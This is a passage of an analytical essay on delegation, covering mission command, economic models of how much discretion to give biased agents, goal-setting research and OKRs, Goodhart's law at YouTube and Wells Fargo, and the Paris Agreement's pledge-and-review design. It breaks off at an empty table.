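Few critics reject mission command itself. Most professionals agree that it is the right approach for the Army, according to NDU Press (2020), and the dispute is over whether the Army practices it. War Room backed its complaint about bureaucracy on home bases with a review of 52 research projects by Army War College students. Senior leaders also blamed mandatory training, which took up time that junior leaders could have used to lead. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) puts more weight on weakened trust inside the institution, and argues that the Army will not get the command culture its doctrine describes unless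 it openly addresses such pressures.

All this is testimony from officers and students, so it does not establish how many soldiers share the complaint. But the mechanism is plausible. A lieutenant who spends most of the year following detailed instructions gets little practice in acting on a purpose, and he learns what his superiors reward. He may then prefer detailed orders, especially when the risk is high. Stewart argues that in armies generally, people who have trained only under precise direction will expect and want it.

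Mission command is even harder in coalitions. Stewart quotes a general with long multinational experience who said that using mission command with people who don't understand it or are uneasy with it is likely to produce chaos. Coalitions therefore tend to use detailed orders instead.

### Better communications and AI

Prussian generals delegated partly because their armies had become too spread out and moved too fast for one headquarters to direct the fighting. Radios, drones and live maps make it much easier for a modern general to intervene, and some officers have concluded that delegation was a necessary evil. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a 1990s prediction that mission command would die with the last company command that was not digital. Others accept that technology makes it easier to micromanage but want commanders to resist doing so.

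Antulio Echevarria and Jacob Biever, writing in the same issue of Military Review as Shattuck, gave a reason why headquarters might never catch up. They argued that better command tools have historically made battles more complex, because commanders use them to direct more moving parts until they reach the limit of what they can handle. On this view, a general may see more than his predecessors did and still have too much to decide. Echevarria and Biever expected that commanders would be tempted to use information technology to control more, and that centralized management would fail.

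AI could filter reports and compare plans faster than a staff can, either to extend a headquarters' reach or to help a captain. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that Western armies, with their tradition of delegation, may be well placed to use it to help captains. The article also warns of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it, particularly under time pressure. A captain who does this loses some of his discretion even if no general overrules him. The argument is mostly conceptual, and the article does not measure whether armies that adopt these tools shift decisions to higher or lower ranks.

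AI tools may also need to understand intent. *How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that reads a commander's freely written intent, shows him its interpretation as a back-brief, and turns that interpretation into a measure for comparing plans in simulation. Platoon commanders of the 11th Airmobile Brigade who tried it were pleasantly surprised by how much it had understood and liked being able to check this. A simulator will rank every plan by that measure, so any misreading the commander misses in the back-brief will affect all the rankings.

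## How much discretion to give

Clearer orders and back-briefs help when an agent has misread the purpose, but they do little when he understands it and has interests of his own, as James Guthrie had in his railroad.

Bengt Holmström set out the economic version of this problem in 1977. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) summarizes it as a problem in which the agent has better information than the principal but biased preferences. To benefit from the agent's information, the principal has to give him some freedom, and the agent will use some of that freedom to serve his own interests. The principal cannot pay the agent according to what he chooses, but can decide in advance which choices to allow.

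### One agent and one decision

Suppose a division manager must decide how much to spend on a new product. The best amount for headquarters is θ million dollars. The manager knows θ, but headquarters knows only that it lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The manager likes large projects and would spend θ + b, where b is his bias. Headquarters' loss is the square of the difference between his spending and θ, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

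The derivations need one fact: if a distance is equally likely to take any value from 0 to k, its square averages k²/3.

If headquarters must give a fixed instruction without knowing θ, it does best to order spending of 1/2. The right amount is anywhere from 0 to 1/2 away from that, so the expected loss is (1/2)²/3 = 1/12, or about 0.083.

**Full discretion.** The manager always overspends by b, so the loss is b².

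**Discretion with a ceiling at 1 − b.** As long as θ is below 1 − 2b, the manager spends θ + b and the loss is b². This happens with probability 1 − 2b. When θ is higher, he would like to exceed the ceiling and has to stop there. The right amount is then at most b above or below the ceiling, so the loss averages only b²/3. Together these give

(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

The best ceiling equals the average right amount in the cases where the manager hits it. In those cases the right amount runs from 1 − 2b to 1, so the best ceiling is the midpoint, 1 − b. A more biased manager therefore gets a lower ceiling. When b reaches 1/2, the ceiling is also 1/2 and the manager always hits it, so it has the same effect as a fixed instruction.

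If b = 0.2, the loss under full discretion is 0.040, about half the loss under the instruction, and a ceiling at 0.8 reduces it to 0.029. If b = 0.35, the loss is 0.123 under full discretion and 0.083 under the instruction, but only 0.065 with a ceiling at 0.65. A principal who compared only full discretion and the instruction would choose the instruction when b = 0.35, and so make no use of what the manager knows.

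Headquarters does not need to know b exactly. If it sets the ceiling at 0.8 for a manager whose bias is actually 0.35, the loss is 0.072, which is still less than under an instruction. With a perfectly loyal manager under the same ceiling, the loss would be about 0.003, because he could not spend more than 0.8 even when he should. Getting the direction of the bias wrong is more serious. The ceiling would not restrict a manager who always wants to spend 0.2 too little, so headquarters would need a floor.

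A statement of purpose helps the manager understand what headquarters is trying to achieve. It can remove whatever part of b comes from misunderstanding and help him choose an amount below the ceiling, but it doesn't affect the part that comes from wanting something else. The ceiling limits him whatever he wants, but it doesn't help him choose between spending 0.3 and 0.5. It also works only if he can't lift it himself. MacArthur, for example, lifted the restriction on troops near the Chinese border on his own.

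A single ceiling is not always the best limit. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which the principal should allow an unbroken range of choices, and shows that these hold when the two parties' preferences are close enough. According to Ball and Gao, earlier work by Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano found that the principal may do best to permit only two options if the bias changes sharply with circumstances.

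### Agents who have to find out

Holmström's agent already knows θ, but many real agents have to work to learn it, and they have less reason to do so if their boss may overrule them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. If their interests are not too far apart, a boss who knows little about a matter will usually approve what a better-informed subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

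Formal authority gives a manager more reason to research projects. Suppose he gains 100 from his own favorite project, 50 on average from his boss's favorite, and nothing if neither of them finds a project worth doing. His boss also investigates, and finds her favorite 60 percent of the time. If she can overrule him, doing his own research raises his expected gain from 30 to 70. If the decision is his, research raises his expected gain from 30 to 100. Delegation therefore increases the benefit of his research from 40 to 70. In Aghion and Tirole's full model, the difference is larger because a boss who has given up the decision also investigates less.

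This hurts the principal whenever she and the agent are both informed and he picks the project she likes less. Aghion and Tirole conclude that she should keep decisions she already understands well from experience, since his research would add little. She also has reason to keep those where his choice could badly hurt other divisions. They also describe a compromise in which he acts without prior approval and she can stop him afterwards, though stopping him is very burdensome for her, so she intervenes only when a great deal is at stake.

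Ball and Gao find that headquarters may want to ban moderate choices. A manager who has learned nothing will spend the amount he guesses is best. If headquarters bans amounts close to that guess, staying uninformed leaves him worse off, so he has a stronger reason to investigate. Under some assumptions about the cost of information, headquarters prefers a slightly biased manager to an unbiased one. This is because an unbiased manager's best guess is also headquarters' best guess, so banning it hurts headquarters more.

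### Asking instead of delegating

Headquarters could also keep the decision and ask the manager what θ is. He would then have a reason to exaggerate, and headquarters would discount what he told it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much information the manager can still convey.

With b = 0.2, the manager can credibly report only whether θ is above or below 0.1. Headquarters then spends the average of the reported range, which is 0.05 for "low" and 0.55 for "high". A manager who sees θ = 0.1 wants to spend 0.3, which is equally far from both amounts, so he gains nothing by lying. He prefers the low amount if θ is below 0.1 and the high amount if it is above. Any other dividing line would give managers on one side of it a reason to misreport. A third range would not fit, because each range has to be 4b, here 0.8, longer than the one below it. The expected loss is (0.1³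 + 0.9³)/12, or 0.061. With b = 0.35, no report is credible, and headquarters has to rely on its own best guess.

| Expected loss to headquarters | b = 0.2 | b = 0.35 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed instruction | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Asking the manager | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion | 0.040 | 0.123 |
| Ceiling at 1 − b | 0.029 | 0.065 |

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein compared asking an agent for information with fully delegating the decision to him. He found that the principal should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's own uncertainty, because a biased agent distorts his reports much more than he would distort the decision. Dessein also found that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict is extreme. With a veto, unlike a ceiling, the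 agent has to guess which choices the principal will let stand.

Whether delegating a decision is better than asking an expert for advice depends on the setting. In *Accept or Reject*, a model of yes-or-no decisions, an uninformed principal gets the same outcome either way. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2016), the expert chooses what to learn about. An expert who will make the decision studies only what matters to him, while one who has to persuade someone else also studies what matters to that person.

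Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested in a laboratory how managers choose between asking workers for information and delegating to them. Only the worker knew which of four situations had occurred. In three of them, the manager and worker preferred the same project out of three. In the fourth, the manager's best project paid her 120 and the worker 10, the worker's best reversed those payoffs, and a compromise paid each of them 80. The manager could ask for a message and then decide, or delegate with some projects ruled out. Managers who delegated ruled out more when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. But the likelihood of conflict had no clear effect on whether managers delegated, and many kept the decision. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and mostly distorted it when interests conflicted,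 so asking worked better than the simplest versions of the theory predict. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a few trusting managers may be enough to make honest messages worthwhile for strategic workers.

### Several agents who must fit together

When several agents' choices have to fit together, as in Grant's simultaneous offensives of 1864, the agents may be able to coordinate without headquarters making more of the decisions. The business historian Alfred Chandler held that companies with many units need a managerial hierarchy to coordinate them, but Alfred Sloan of General Motors thought that divisions could often coordinate themselves. In 1923 he set up a General Technical Committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged information, and he left the division managers' authority intact.

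*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models a company with two divisions. Each division has local conditions that only its manager can see, and it loses money if its decision fits those conditions badly or differs from the other division's decision. Each manager puts a weight λ on their own division's profit and 1 − λ on the other's, so a manager with λ = 1/2 is impartial and one with λ = 1 is wholly selfish. The managers either talk to each other and decide separately, or report to a headquarters that makes both decisions to maximize total profit.

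Managers tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because headquarters has interests closer to their own. But as coordination becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to local conditions and imposes more of a compromise, so each manager exaggerates his case more. When managers talk to each other, they have less reason to exaggerate as coordination becomes more important, because each has more to lose from a mismatch and listens more closely.

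If λ is below 17/28, or about 0.61, letting the divisions decide is better however much coordination matters. Headquarters does better only when managers are quite selfish and coordination is important enough. The divisions' advantage can be very small. When coordination and local fit matter equally and λ = 0.6, the formulas give a loss of 0.420 if the divisions decide and 0.421 if headquarters does, relative to the total variance in local conditions. At λ = 0.9 the losses are 0.478 and 0.454, a larger gap, in favor of headquarters. For fairly cooperative managers, then, the model mostly removes an argument for centralizing. It also assumes that managers can talk before they act, which the captain at Harl could not do.

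### When one failure spoils the whole

In both models, a bad decision does more harm the further it is from the right one, and a good decision elsewhere can make up for it. In a weakest-link problem, the outcome depends on the least careful actor, and the others cannot compensate. Suppose ten actors each stay within a vital limit with probability 0.95. If their failures are independent, the probability that all ten do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Raising that joint probability to 0.95 would require each actor to stay within the limit with probability of about 0.995. With fifty actors at 0.95 each, the probability that all stay within the limit is below 0.08.

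Battles often leave more room for failure. If an attack needs only eight of ten units to do their part, and each does so with probability 0.95, it succeeds about 99 percent of the time. The scattered paratroopers in Sicily were still useful because no single group was indispensable. A commander can tolerate honest mistakes under these conditions, but not when any single mistake would lose the war.

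The figure of 0.60 assumes that the ten actors fail independently. The chance of no failure would be 0.95 if a shared cause meant all ten only ever failed together, and 0.50 if no two ever failed at once. Rivalry can also lower each actor's reliability, because an actor who sees a competitor cross the limit has more reason to cross it too.

Effort is better spent here on the least reliable actor than on the average one. If nine actors are 99 percent reliable and the tenth is 70 percent reliable, the probability that all ten stay within the limit is 0.64. Making one of the nine perfect raises this only to 0.65, while making the tenth 95 percent reliable raises it to 0.87. A shared purpose may attract the nine who already care about it, but the tenth probably needs an enforced limit.

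### Purposes and principals the models take for granted

All these models assume an undisputed purpose. θ is the right action by definition, and b measures how far the agent would stray from it. If two owners of a company disagree about its purpose, each has a different θ, and they may disagree about whether a manager is biased. Neither can calculate the right ceiling until they agree on the purpose.

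The model also assumes that the principal's preferences are fixed, so the agent can mislead the principal about local conditions but cannot change what the principal wants. Real agents regularly do change what their principals want, since they write the reports, hire the staff, and often know the subject better than anyone who might object. A ceiling gives little protection if the agent can convince the principal that a higher one was intended all along.

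Most importantly for any goal that rivals would share, each of these models has a principal who sets the ceiling or gives the decision to whoever will use it best for the company as a whole. Rival states and AI developers would have to set their own limits, and the arithmetic shows why they might not. With b = 0.2, the ceiling lowers headquarters' loss by 0.011. If the manager's loss is the squared distance from what he wants, the same ceiling raises it by 0.021, so he would never choose it for himself. He might accept it in exchange for limits on others whose excesses hurt him, if he could check that they were keeping to those limits.

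## Goals, OKRs and north-star metrics in organizations

Company executives often give managers numerical targets. Psychologists have tested such targets far more thoroughly than anyone has tested commander's intent.

### What a goal does

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed goal-setting theory from the 1960s onward. Its central claim is that people who accept a specific, difficult goal do better than people who are told to do their best. "Do your best" lets each person decide what is good enough. *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation* (Seijts, Latham and colleagues, 2004) counts more than 500 supporting studies. Experimenters typically set the difficult goal at a level that only 10 to 25 percent of earlier participants reached.

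Locke and Latham say that goals direct attention to some activities and away from others, raise effort, make people persist, and prompt them to use or look for better strategies. Loggers at the timber company Weyerhaeuser showed at least the first and last of these effects. They had been underloading their trucks, partly because overloading was illegal and they found the weight hard to judge. The company asked them to load to 94 percent of the legal limit, and some drivers suggested small changes to the trucks that made the weight easier to estimate. Latham and Baldes (1981), in *The ‘Practical Significance’ of Locke’s Theory of Goal Setting*, followed 36 trucks in six logging operations for 12 months. Loads improved as soon as the company assigned the goal, and its accountants estimated that the same gain would otherwise have cost a quarter of a million dollars. The study had no comparison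 group, but the jump was sudden enough to make other explanations unlikely.

For a goal to work well, people have to be committed to it, get feedback on their progress, and be able to reach it. Goals also help less on complex tasks. Robert Wood, Anthony Mento and Locke combined 125 studies in 1987 and found a benefit of about 0.76 standard deviations on easy tasks such as brainstorming, and about 0.42 on complex ones such as business simulations and scientific work. This means the average person with a goal outperformed about 78 percent of those without one on the easy tasks and about 66 percent on the complex ones.

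Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends (2011), in *The effect of goal setting on group performance*, found that specific, difficult goals also help groups, improving performance by 0.80 standard deviations over vague ones. Unexpectedly, the complexity of the task made no clear difference. Individual goals lowered group performance by 1.75 standard deviations when each member aimed to maximize their own performance, but raised it by 1.20 when each aimed to maximize their contribution to the group. These two figures rest on only six and four effect sizes, so their direction is more believable than their size. The direction fits the model of two divisions that have to coordinate, since a manager with a purely personal target has a reason to put more weight on his own division.

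A vague goal may even work better for such groups. In two experiments with a tower-building task, van Mierlo and Kleingeld (2010), in *Goals, Strategies, and Group Performance*, found that individual goals led to low cooperation and poor results, while groups with nonspecific goals unexpectedly cooperated and performed well. One possible reason is that a difficult quantity goal encourages risk-taking, which is a bad idea in a task that needs accuracy as well as speed.

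### When nobody knows the route

All this assumes that people roughly know how to do the work. Seijts and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They had 170 business students each run a cell phone company, which started with a 7 percent market share, through 13 simulated years. Students made choices in ten areas, including pricing, research and borrowing, and saw their results after each year. For the first eight years, five strategies worked, including buying licenses in every available market. Then the industry was deregulated, after students had received several warnings. The old strategies became much less effective, and forming alliances and containing costs now worked best.

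The researchers told every student that market share was the most important measure. They then randomly assigned students to do their best, to reach a 21 percent share (a performance goal, which specifies a result), or to identify and implement at least six strategies for gaining share (a learning goal, which specifies how much to find out).

| Goal | Average share, year 2 | Year 8 | Year 13 | Reached 21 percent |
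| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do your best | 6.7% | 6.0% | 7.5% | 6 of 59 |
| 21 percent share | 6.7% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 1 of 61 |
| Six strategies | 7.7% | 9.0% | 11.1% | 8 of 50 |

Students with the performance goal of 21 percent ended slightly below where they had started, and only one of them reached it. Students with the learning goal sought more information and spent about eight minutes on each year's decisions, compared with seven for the other group. They were also more committed to their goal, perhaps because the other students could see that they were failing. Results varied widely within each group, though, and most students with the learning goal also fell short of 21 percent.

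The usual explanation is that attention is limited. People still learning how a task works have little left for tracking their progress toward a target. Seijts and colleagues cite an earlier air traffic control simulation in which novices with a specific, high target did worse than novices told to do their best. Seijts and Latham (2005), in *Learning versus performance goals*, therefore recommend learning goals when people need knowledge more than effort. Once people know how to do a task, a learning goal wastes their attention and performance falls.

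The experiment's design somewhat favored the learning goal. Only the students given that goal were told that thinking about strategies leads to better performance. Their target of six strategies was also close to the number that worked in the simulation, whereas a company entering a new market doesn't know how many good strategies there are to find.

The advantage also seems to disappear in teams. *Goal setting in teams* (Nahrgang, DeRue and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 80 four-person teams defended a region in a military simulation. Some teams were told to learn six specific aspects of the task, such as how to tell enemy forces apart, some were told to do their best to learn the task, and the rest had to reach set scores in attack and defense. Teams with the six learning objectives did worst, especially in the complex version, where they shared less information and helped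 one another less. Brown and Seijts (2006) got a similar result with 38 student teams. But Nahrgang and colleagues told their teams what to learn, after 90 minutes of training, whereas the students with the cell phone companies had to discover what worked. The team result may be stronger evidence against giving people a list of things to learn than against asking them to find out what works.

### OKRs from Intel to Google

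Andrew Grove, who later became Intel's chief executive, adopted management by objectives, which the management writer Peter Drucker had popularized in the 1950s. In his book *High Output Management*, Grove reduced it to two questions: where do I want to go, and how will I pace myself to see if I am getting there? The first answer is an objective, and the second is a set of key results. Together they are now called OKRs.

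John Doerr, who had learned to use objectives and key results (OKRs) at Intel, brought them to Google in 1999 as an investor, when the company had a few dozen employees. In the system he describes in *Measure What Matters*, leaders set a few objectives for the company, and teams and individuals write their own, some derived from the company's and some proposed from below. Everyone can read everyone else's. At the end of the quarter, people score each key result from 0 to 1. If a team meant to cut a page's loading time from three seconds to two and got it down to 2.4, it would score 0.6.

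Google distinguishes committed goals, which a team should meet in full, from aspirational ones, where a score of about 0.7 is good. A team that scores 1.0 on every aspirational goal has probably set them too low. This is a sensible way to encourage ambition, but people outside the team need to know which kind of goal a score belongs to before they can interpret it.

Google also keeps the scores apart from pay. If bonuses depended on the scores, teams would have a reason to propose easy goals and call them difficult, much as the division manager exaggerates when headquarters asks him what to spend. Grove had a further reason: he thought a supervisor who judged a subordinate mechanically by his list of objectives was behaving unprofessionally, and so was a subordinate who passed up an emerging opportunity because it wasn't on the list. His example was Columbus, who failed to find the trade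 route he had promised but served Queen Isabella's larger aim of enriching Spain.

Key results can limit the discretion that an objective gives. In 1980 Intel wanted to establish its 8086 as the fastest family of 16-bit processors. The key results that Doerr reproduces include publishing five benchmarks, getting a faster version into production and delivering samples of a companion chip by 15 June. These are mostly tasks, which suited a company that already knew what it had to do but left engineers less room than the objective suggests. A key result such as "half of new users return within a week" leaves the method open, though only if the team can influence the number and somebody can measure it within the quarter.

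### YouTube's billion hours

OKRs change every few months, while a north-star metric is meant to last for years. Product managers generally look for a number that rises when customers get something they value, that predicts the company's long-term income, and that many teams can affect. A home-rental site might choose nights booked over registered users, since people can register and never travel. The company should also ask how someone could raise the number without helping the customer. To guard against this, Grove recommended pairing each indicator with another that would expose any harm done in pursuit of the first. A manager who cut inventory, for example, would also have to report shortages.

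YouTube used to optimize its recommendations for views, but views were a poor guide to whether people liked what they found, because a misleading title or thumbnail could attract someone who left after a few seconds. Cristos Goodrow, who led search and recommendations, argued for optimizing watch time instead. When YouTube put watch time into its recommendations in 2012, views fell by 20 percent. Without an agreed metric, a company would have had trouble judging whether that drop was a disaster.

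Late that year YouTube's leaders set a goal of a billion hours of watching a day by the end of 2016. People were watching about 100 million hours a day, so the goal called for tenfold growth in four years, or 78 percent a year. It set the metric and the deadline, and teams could compare different kinds of projects by the hours they would add.

The goal did not specify the projects. The YouTube OKRs that Doerr prints divided the growth among the main app, search and television screens, and included goals for gaming, children's viewing and virtual reality. Engineers also looked for tiny improvements. Goodrow recalls that a change was worth making if it increased watch time by 0.2 percent, and that they found around 150 such changes in 2016. That many increases of 0.2 percent would compound to about 35 percent. YouTube passed a billion hours that October.

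Watch time counted every hour equally, whether or not the viewer was glad of it afterward or the video was accurate. YouTube did have limits outside the metric, and by its own account had kept racy and violent videos out of recommendations since 2011. It later found sensational tabloid videos on people's home pages and began to demote them. In 2019 it started recommending less of what it called borderline content, such as false claims about historic events. It also began surveying viewers to estimate "valued watch time", the time they considered well spent. Former employees told Bloomberg in 2019 that executives had set aside warnings about toxic videos while pursuing growth.

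It is uncertain how much harm the goal did. A study in *Science Advances* by Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tracked Americans' browsing in 2020 and found that most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already held resentful views. YouTube rarely recommended such channels to people who weren't already following them or similar ones. But the data came from after the 2019 changes, so the study can't show what the recommendations did during the push for a billion hours.

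### Goodhart's law and Wells Fargo

YouTube's trouble with views is an example of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when a government uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put it more generally: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

For example, suppose a bank employee has 400 minutes a day for selling. It takes her 50 minutes to find a customer who wants a new account, and five minutes to open one that nobody asked for. She can meet a target of eight accounts honestly. If the bank raises the target to 20, she can open at most six wanted accounts and must open 14 unwanted ones to reach it. Her reported sales rise to two and a half times their previous level, but she serves two fewer customers. The number of accounts was a good measure of service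 only while she had little reason to open unwanted ones.

Wells Fargo had long treated the number of products per household as a sign of strong customer relationships, and it gave branch employees sales targets and incentive pay to raise it. According to a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau order of September 2016, the bank's own analysis found that employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers may not have authorized. Employees moved customers' money into new accounts to make the accounts look active, and made up email addresses to enroll people in online banking. In a 2020 settlement with the Justice Department, the bank paid $3 billion and admitted that between 2002 and 2016 it had pressed employees to meet unrealistic sales goals, which led thousands of them to provide millions of accounts or products under false pretenses or without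 consent.

Delegation made the misconduct at Wells Fargo harder to stop. The company's independent directors reported in 2017, after an investigation, that its decentralized structure had given too much autonomy to the leaders of the retail bank, who resisted outside scrutiny. One of the company's principles was to run a business "like you own it". Wells Fargo fired thousands of employees for misconduct, but for years it treated the cases as individual wrongdoing rather than as feedback on its sales targets. It did not end product sales goals for retail bankers until October 2016.

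*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) suggests that targets can encourage dishonesty even when managers don't press for results. The researchers asked 154 students to make words from seven letters in each of seven one-minute rounds. Some were told to do their best, some had a goal of nine words a round, and some had the same goal and received $2 for each round they met it. Students then checked their own work and reported, apparently anonymously, whether they had made nine valid words. An extra round with a unique set of letters let the researchers match each workbook with its answer sheet without identifying the student.

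Students with a goal falsely claimed success in an average of 11 percent of the rounds they had missed, compared with 3 percent for students told to do their best. Among students with a goal, the rate was 13 percent with the payment and 8 percent without it. Students were most likely to lie when they had just fallen short. The goals didn't significantly increase the number of valid words, possibly because students could do little more in one minute. Most students were honest most of the time, and a real employer would check more carefully. Still, some students lied about meeting unpaid goals, so keeping OKRs separate from pay probably reduces cheating without eliminating it. *Motivated to disengage* likewise argues that the hope of a reward doesn't fully explain why people behave unethically in pursuit of high goals.

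### Wild goals or wrong goals

*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known case against goal setting. It accepts that specific, difficult goals improve performance on what they cover, but argues that researchers have neglected the harm they do elsewhere. Sears gave its auto repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and staff overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs. Ford wanted the Pinto to weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and be ready for 1970. Managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the car went on sale with a fuel tank that could ignite in a collision.

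Ordóñez and colleagues also cite an experiment by Barry Staw and Richard Boettger, who asked students to proofread a paragraph that contained grammar and content errors. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students given a goal for only one. The students had no reason to cheat. The goal directed their attention, as Locke and Latham say goals do, and they overlooked what it left out. Ordóñez and colleagues want managers to treat goals like a prescription drug, with careful dosing and supervision.

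Locke and Latham replied in an article the same year, asking whether their critics had "abandoned good scholarship". They objected that the critics relied on anecdotes and chose their evidence selectively from hundreds of studies. They also pointed out that goal-setting researchers had already described many of these pitfalls. They blamed what happened at Enron and Sears on leaders who chose the wrong goals or tolerated dishonesty, and argued that the remedy is better goals and better leaders. The critics answered with *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*.

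Locke and Latham are right about the anecdotes, since scandals become famous because they went badly, and no one has counted the companies that set similar targets without trouble. But their remedy requires leaders to foresee how a target will go wrong, which is hard when they know less than the people doing the work. Sears could have guessed that mechanics paid for selling repairs would sell too many. It is less clear that YouTube's leaders could have listed in 2012 everything that watch time would fail to measure.

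### The evidence for OKRs themselves

Advocates of OKRs often cite the laboratory evidence. Elegant Hack, a blog by an OKR practitioner, calls the meta-analysis by Kleingeld and colleagues a gold mine for people who work with OKRs. The meta-analysis supports one part of the method, giving a group a specific and difficult goal. It doesn't test quarterly resets, public scores, goals that people write for themselves, or the rule that 0.7 counts as success. That rule might weaken commitment, since people know they needn't reach the goal, or it might make them less inclined to lie about a near miss.

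Most goal-setting experiments give people one task for an hour or so, while an OKR usually combines several key results over a quarter. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a stock selection task in which people given difficult goals for both quantity and quality sacrificed quality. A team with one key result for features shipped and another for reliability may sacrifice reliability, especially if it is harder to measure.

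Evidence from companies is thinner. Kleingeld and colleagues noted a "striking lack" of recent field studies even on ordinary group goals. Work on OKRs consists mostly of case studies, interviews and surveys, such as the 2024 study by Jenna Butler, Thomas Zimmermann and Christian Bird of how software teams at a large company use them. These methods can show where people find OKRs confusing or burdensome, but not whether they would have done better with another system. Doerr's success stories have the same limitation. Google grew enormously while using OKRs, but its very good search engine could also explain that growth. Doerr also chose the stories himself and had invested in some of the companies.

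A company could test OKRs fairly cheaply by introducing them to randomly chosen teams first and comparing those teams with the ones still waiting. It would have to judge both groups on an outcome that isn't among any team's key results, because a team is likely to do better on whatever it has just promised to measure.

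## The Paris Agreement's temperature goal and national pledges

The Paris Agreement resembles a set of OKRs in which everyone shares one objective and each participant writes its own key results. Nearly 200 countries adopted it in December 2015. It sets a limit on global warming, and each country decides its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Governments review the pledges at intervals, so the arrangement is called pledge and review. Unlike a company, it has no management that can reject a weak pledge or replace whoever made it.

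### Why governments gave up negotiated targets

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, by contrast, governments negotiated a binding emissions target for each industrialized country. Together, the targets came to about 5 percent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent of it, in the next period.

This penalty could only affect countries that stayed in the treaty. Before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any such treaty unless developing countries also took on commitments, and the United States never ratified it. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave. Japan and Russia refused targets for a second period. China, which had no target, had become the world's largest emitter, so the targets covered a shrinking share of global emissions.

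Governments tried and failed to negotiate a broader successor to the Kyoto Protocol in Copenhagen in 2009. They instead produced a short accord that named 2°C as the limit on warming and invited countries to list the cuts they were prepared to make. In 2015, the Paris Agreement made national pledges of this kind part of a treaty.

### How the Agreement works

Article 2 sets the goal of holding warming to "well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels" and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The goal applies to the world as a whole, and no article divides it into national shares. It has no date, and the text leaves open whether temperatures may pass 1.5 °C and come back down.

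Under Article 4, each country must submit a nationally determined contribution (NDC), replace it every five years, and take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, but it has no legal duty to achieve it. Each country chooses the size of its pledge, the base year, the sectors covered and the unit of measurement, so one may promise to cut its total emissions and another to cut emissions relative to the size of its economy. Many poorer countries make part of their pledge conditional on foreign funding.

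Each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the last one. Binding duties in the treaty use "shall", and lawyers generally read "will" as an expectation. On the last day in Paris, the American delegation found "shall" in a sentence about rich countries' targets, and the conference changed it to "should" because a legally binding target would probably have needed the Senate's approval.

Under Article 13, countries report their emissions and progress every two years, technical experts review the reports, and other governments can ask questions. Under Article 14, governments hold a global stocktake every five years to assess their collective progress, but it does not grade individual countries. The first ended in Dubai in 2023 with a call to triple renewable energy capacity and transition away from fossil fuels. The next is due in 2028, though National Herald's *World must cut emissions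 by 18 pc by 2030* notes that the UN's climate science panel may not finish its next assessment in time.

Article 15 sets up a compliance committee, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". If a country fails to submit an NDC or a report, the committee can talk to its government and recommend a plan. It cannot judge whether an NDC is good enough.

The Paris Agreement mostly binds countries to a procedure and leaves the substance of their pledges largely to their discretion. Many countries missed even the binding deadline of February 2025 for submitting their 2035 pledges. Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) reports that by that September only 60 countries, with 63 percent of global emissions, had submitted or announced one.

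### What the pledges add up to

The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report compares pledges and policies with the temperature goal. UNEP published the 2026 edition on 21 October. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, but would be 2.6°C if countries met all their pledges and 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets.

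In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The pledges would cut this by 11 to 15 percent by 2035, while the path that exceeds 1.5°C by the least requires a cut of 45 percent. The difference in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes, more than a quarter of current emissions, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Even staying below 2°C would require cutting 6 billion tonnes more than the pledges would.

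The pledges stop at 2035, so UNEP's figure of 2.6°C assumes that countries keep making similar efforts for the rest of the century. UNEP gives a 66 percent chance that warming would then stay within 2.6°C.

Countries may miss their pledges, and some may meet them only because the pledges are weak. Under current policies, only six members of the G20 group of large economies are likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. India's target limits emissions relative to the size of its economy, so it can meet the target while its total emissions rise. Rogelj (2026), who co-wrote the report, remarks that countries on track have typically set targets much weaker than their current trends would deliver. Google would similarly consider a team's aspirational goals too easy if the team scored 1.0 on all of them.

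Comparing the 2026 figures with earlier ones is difficult.

| Warming by 2100 if countries | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
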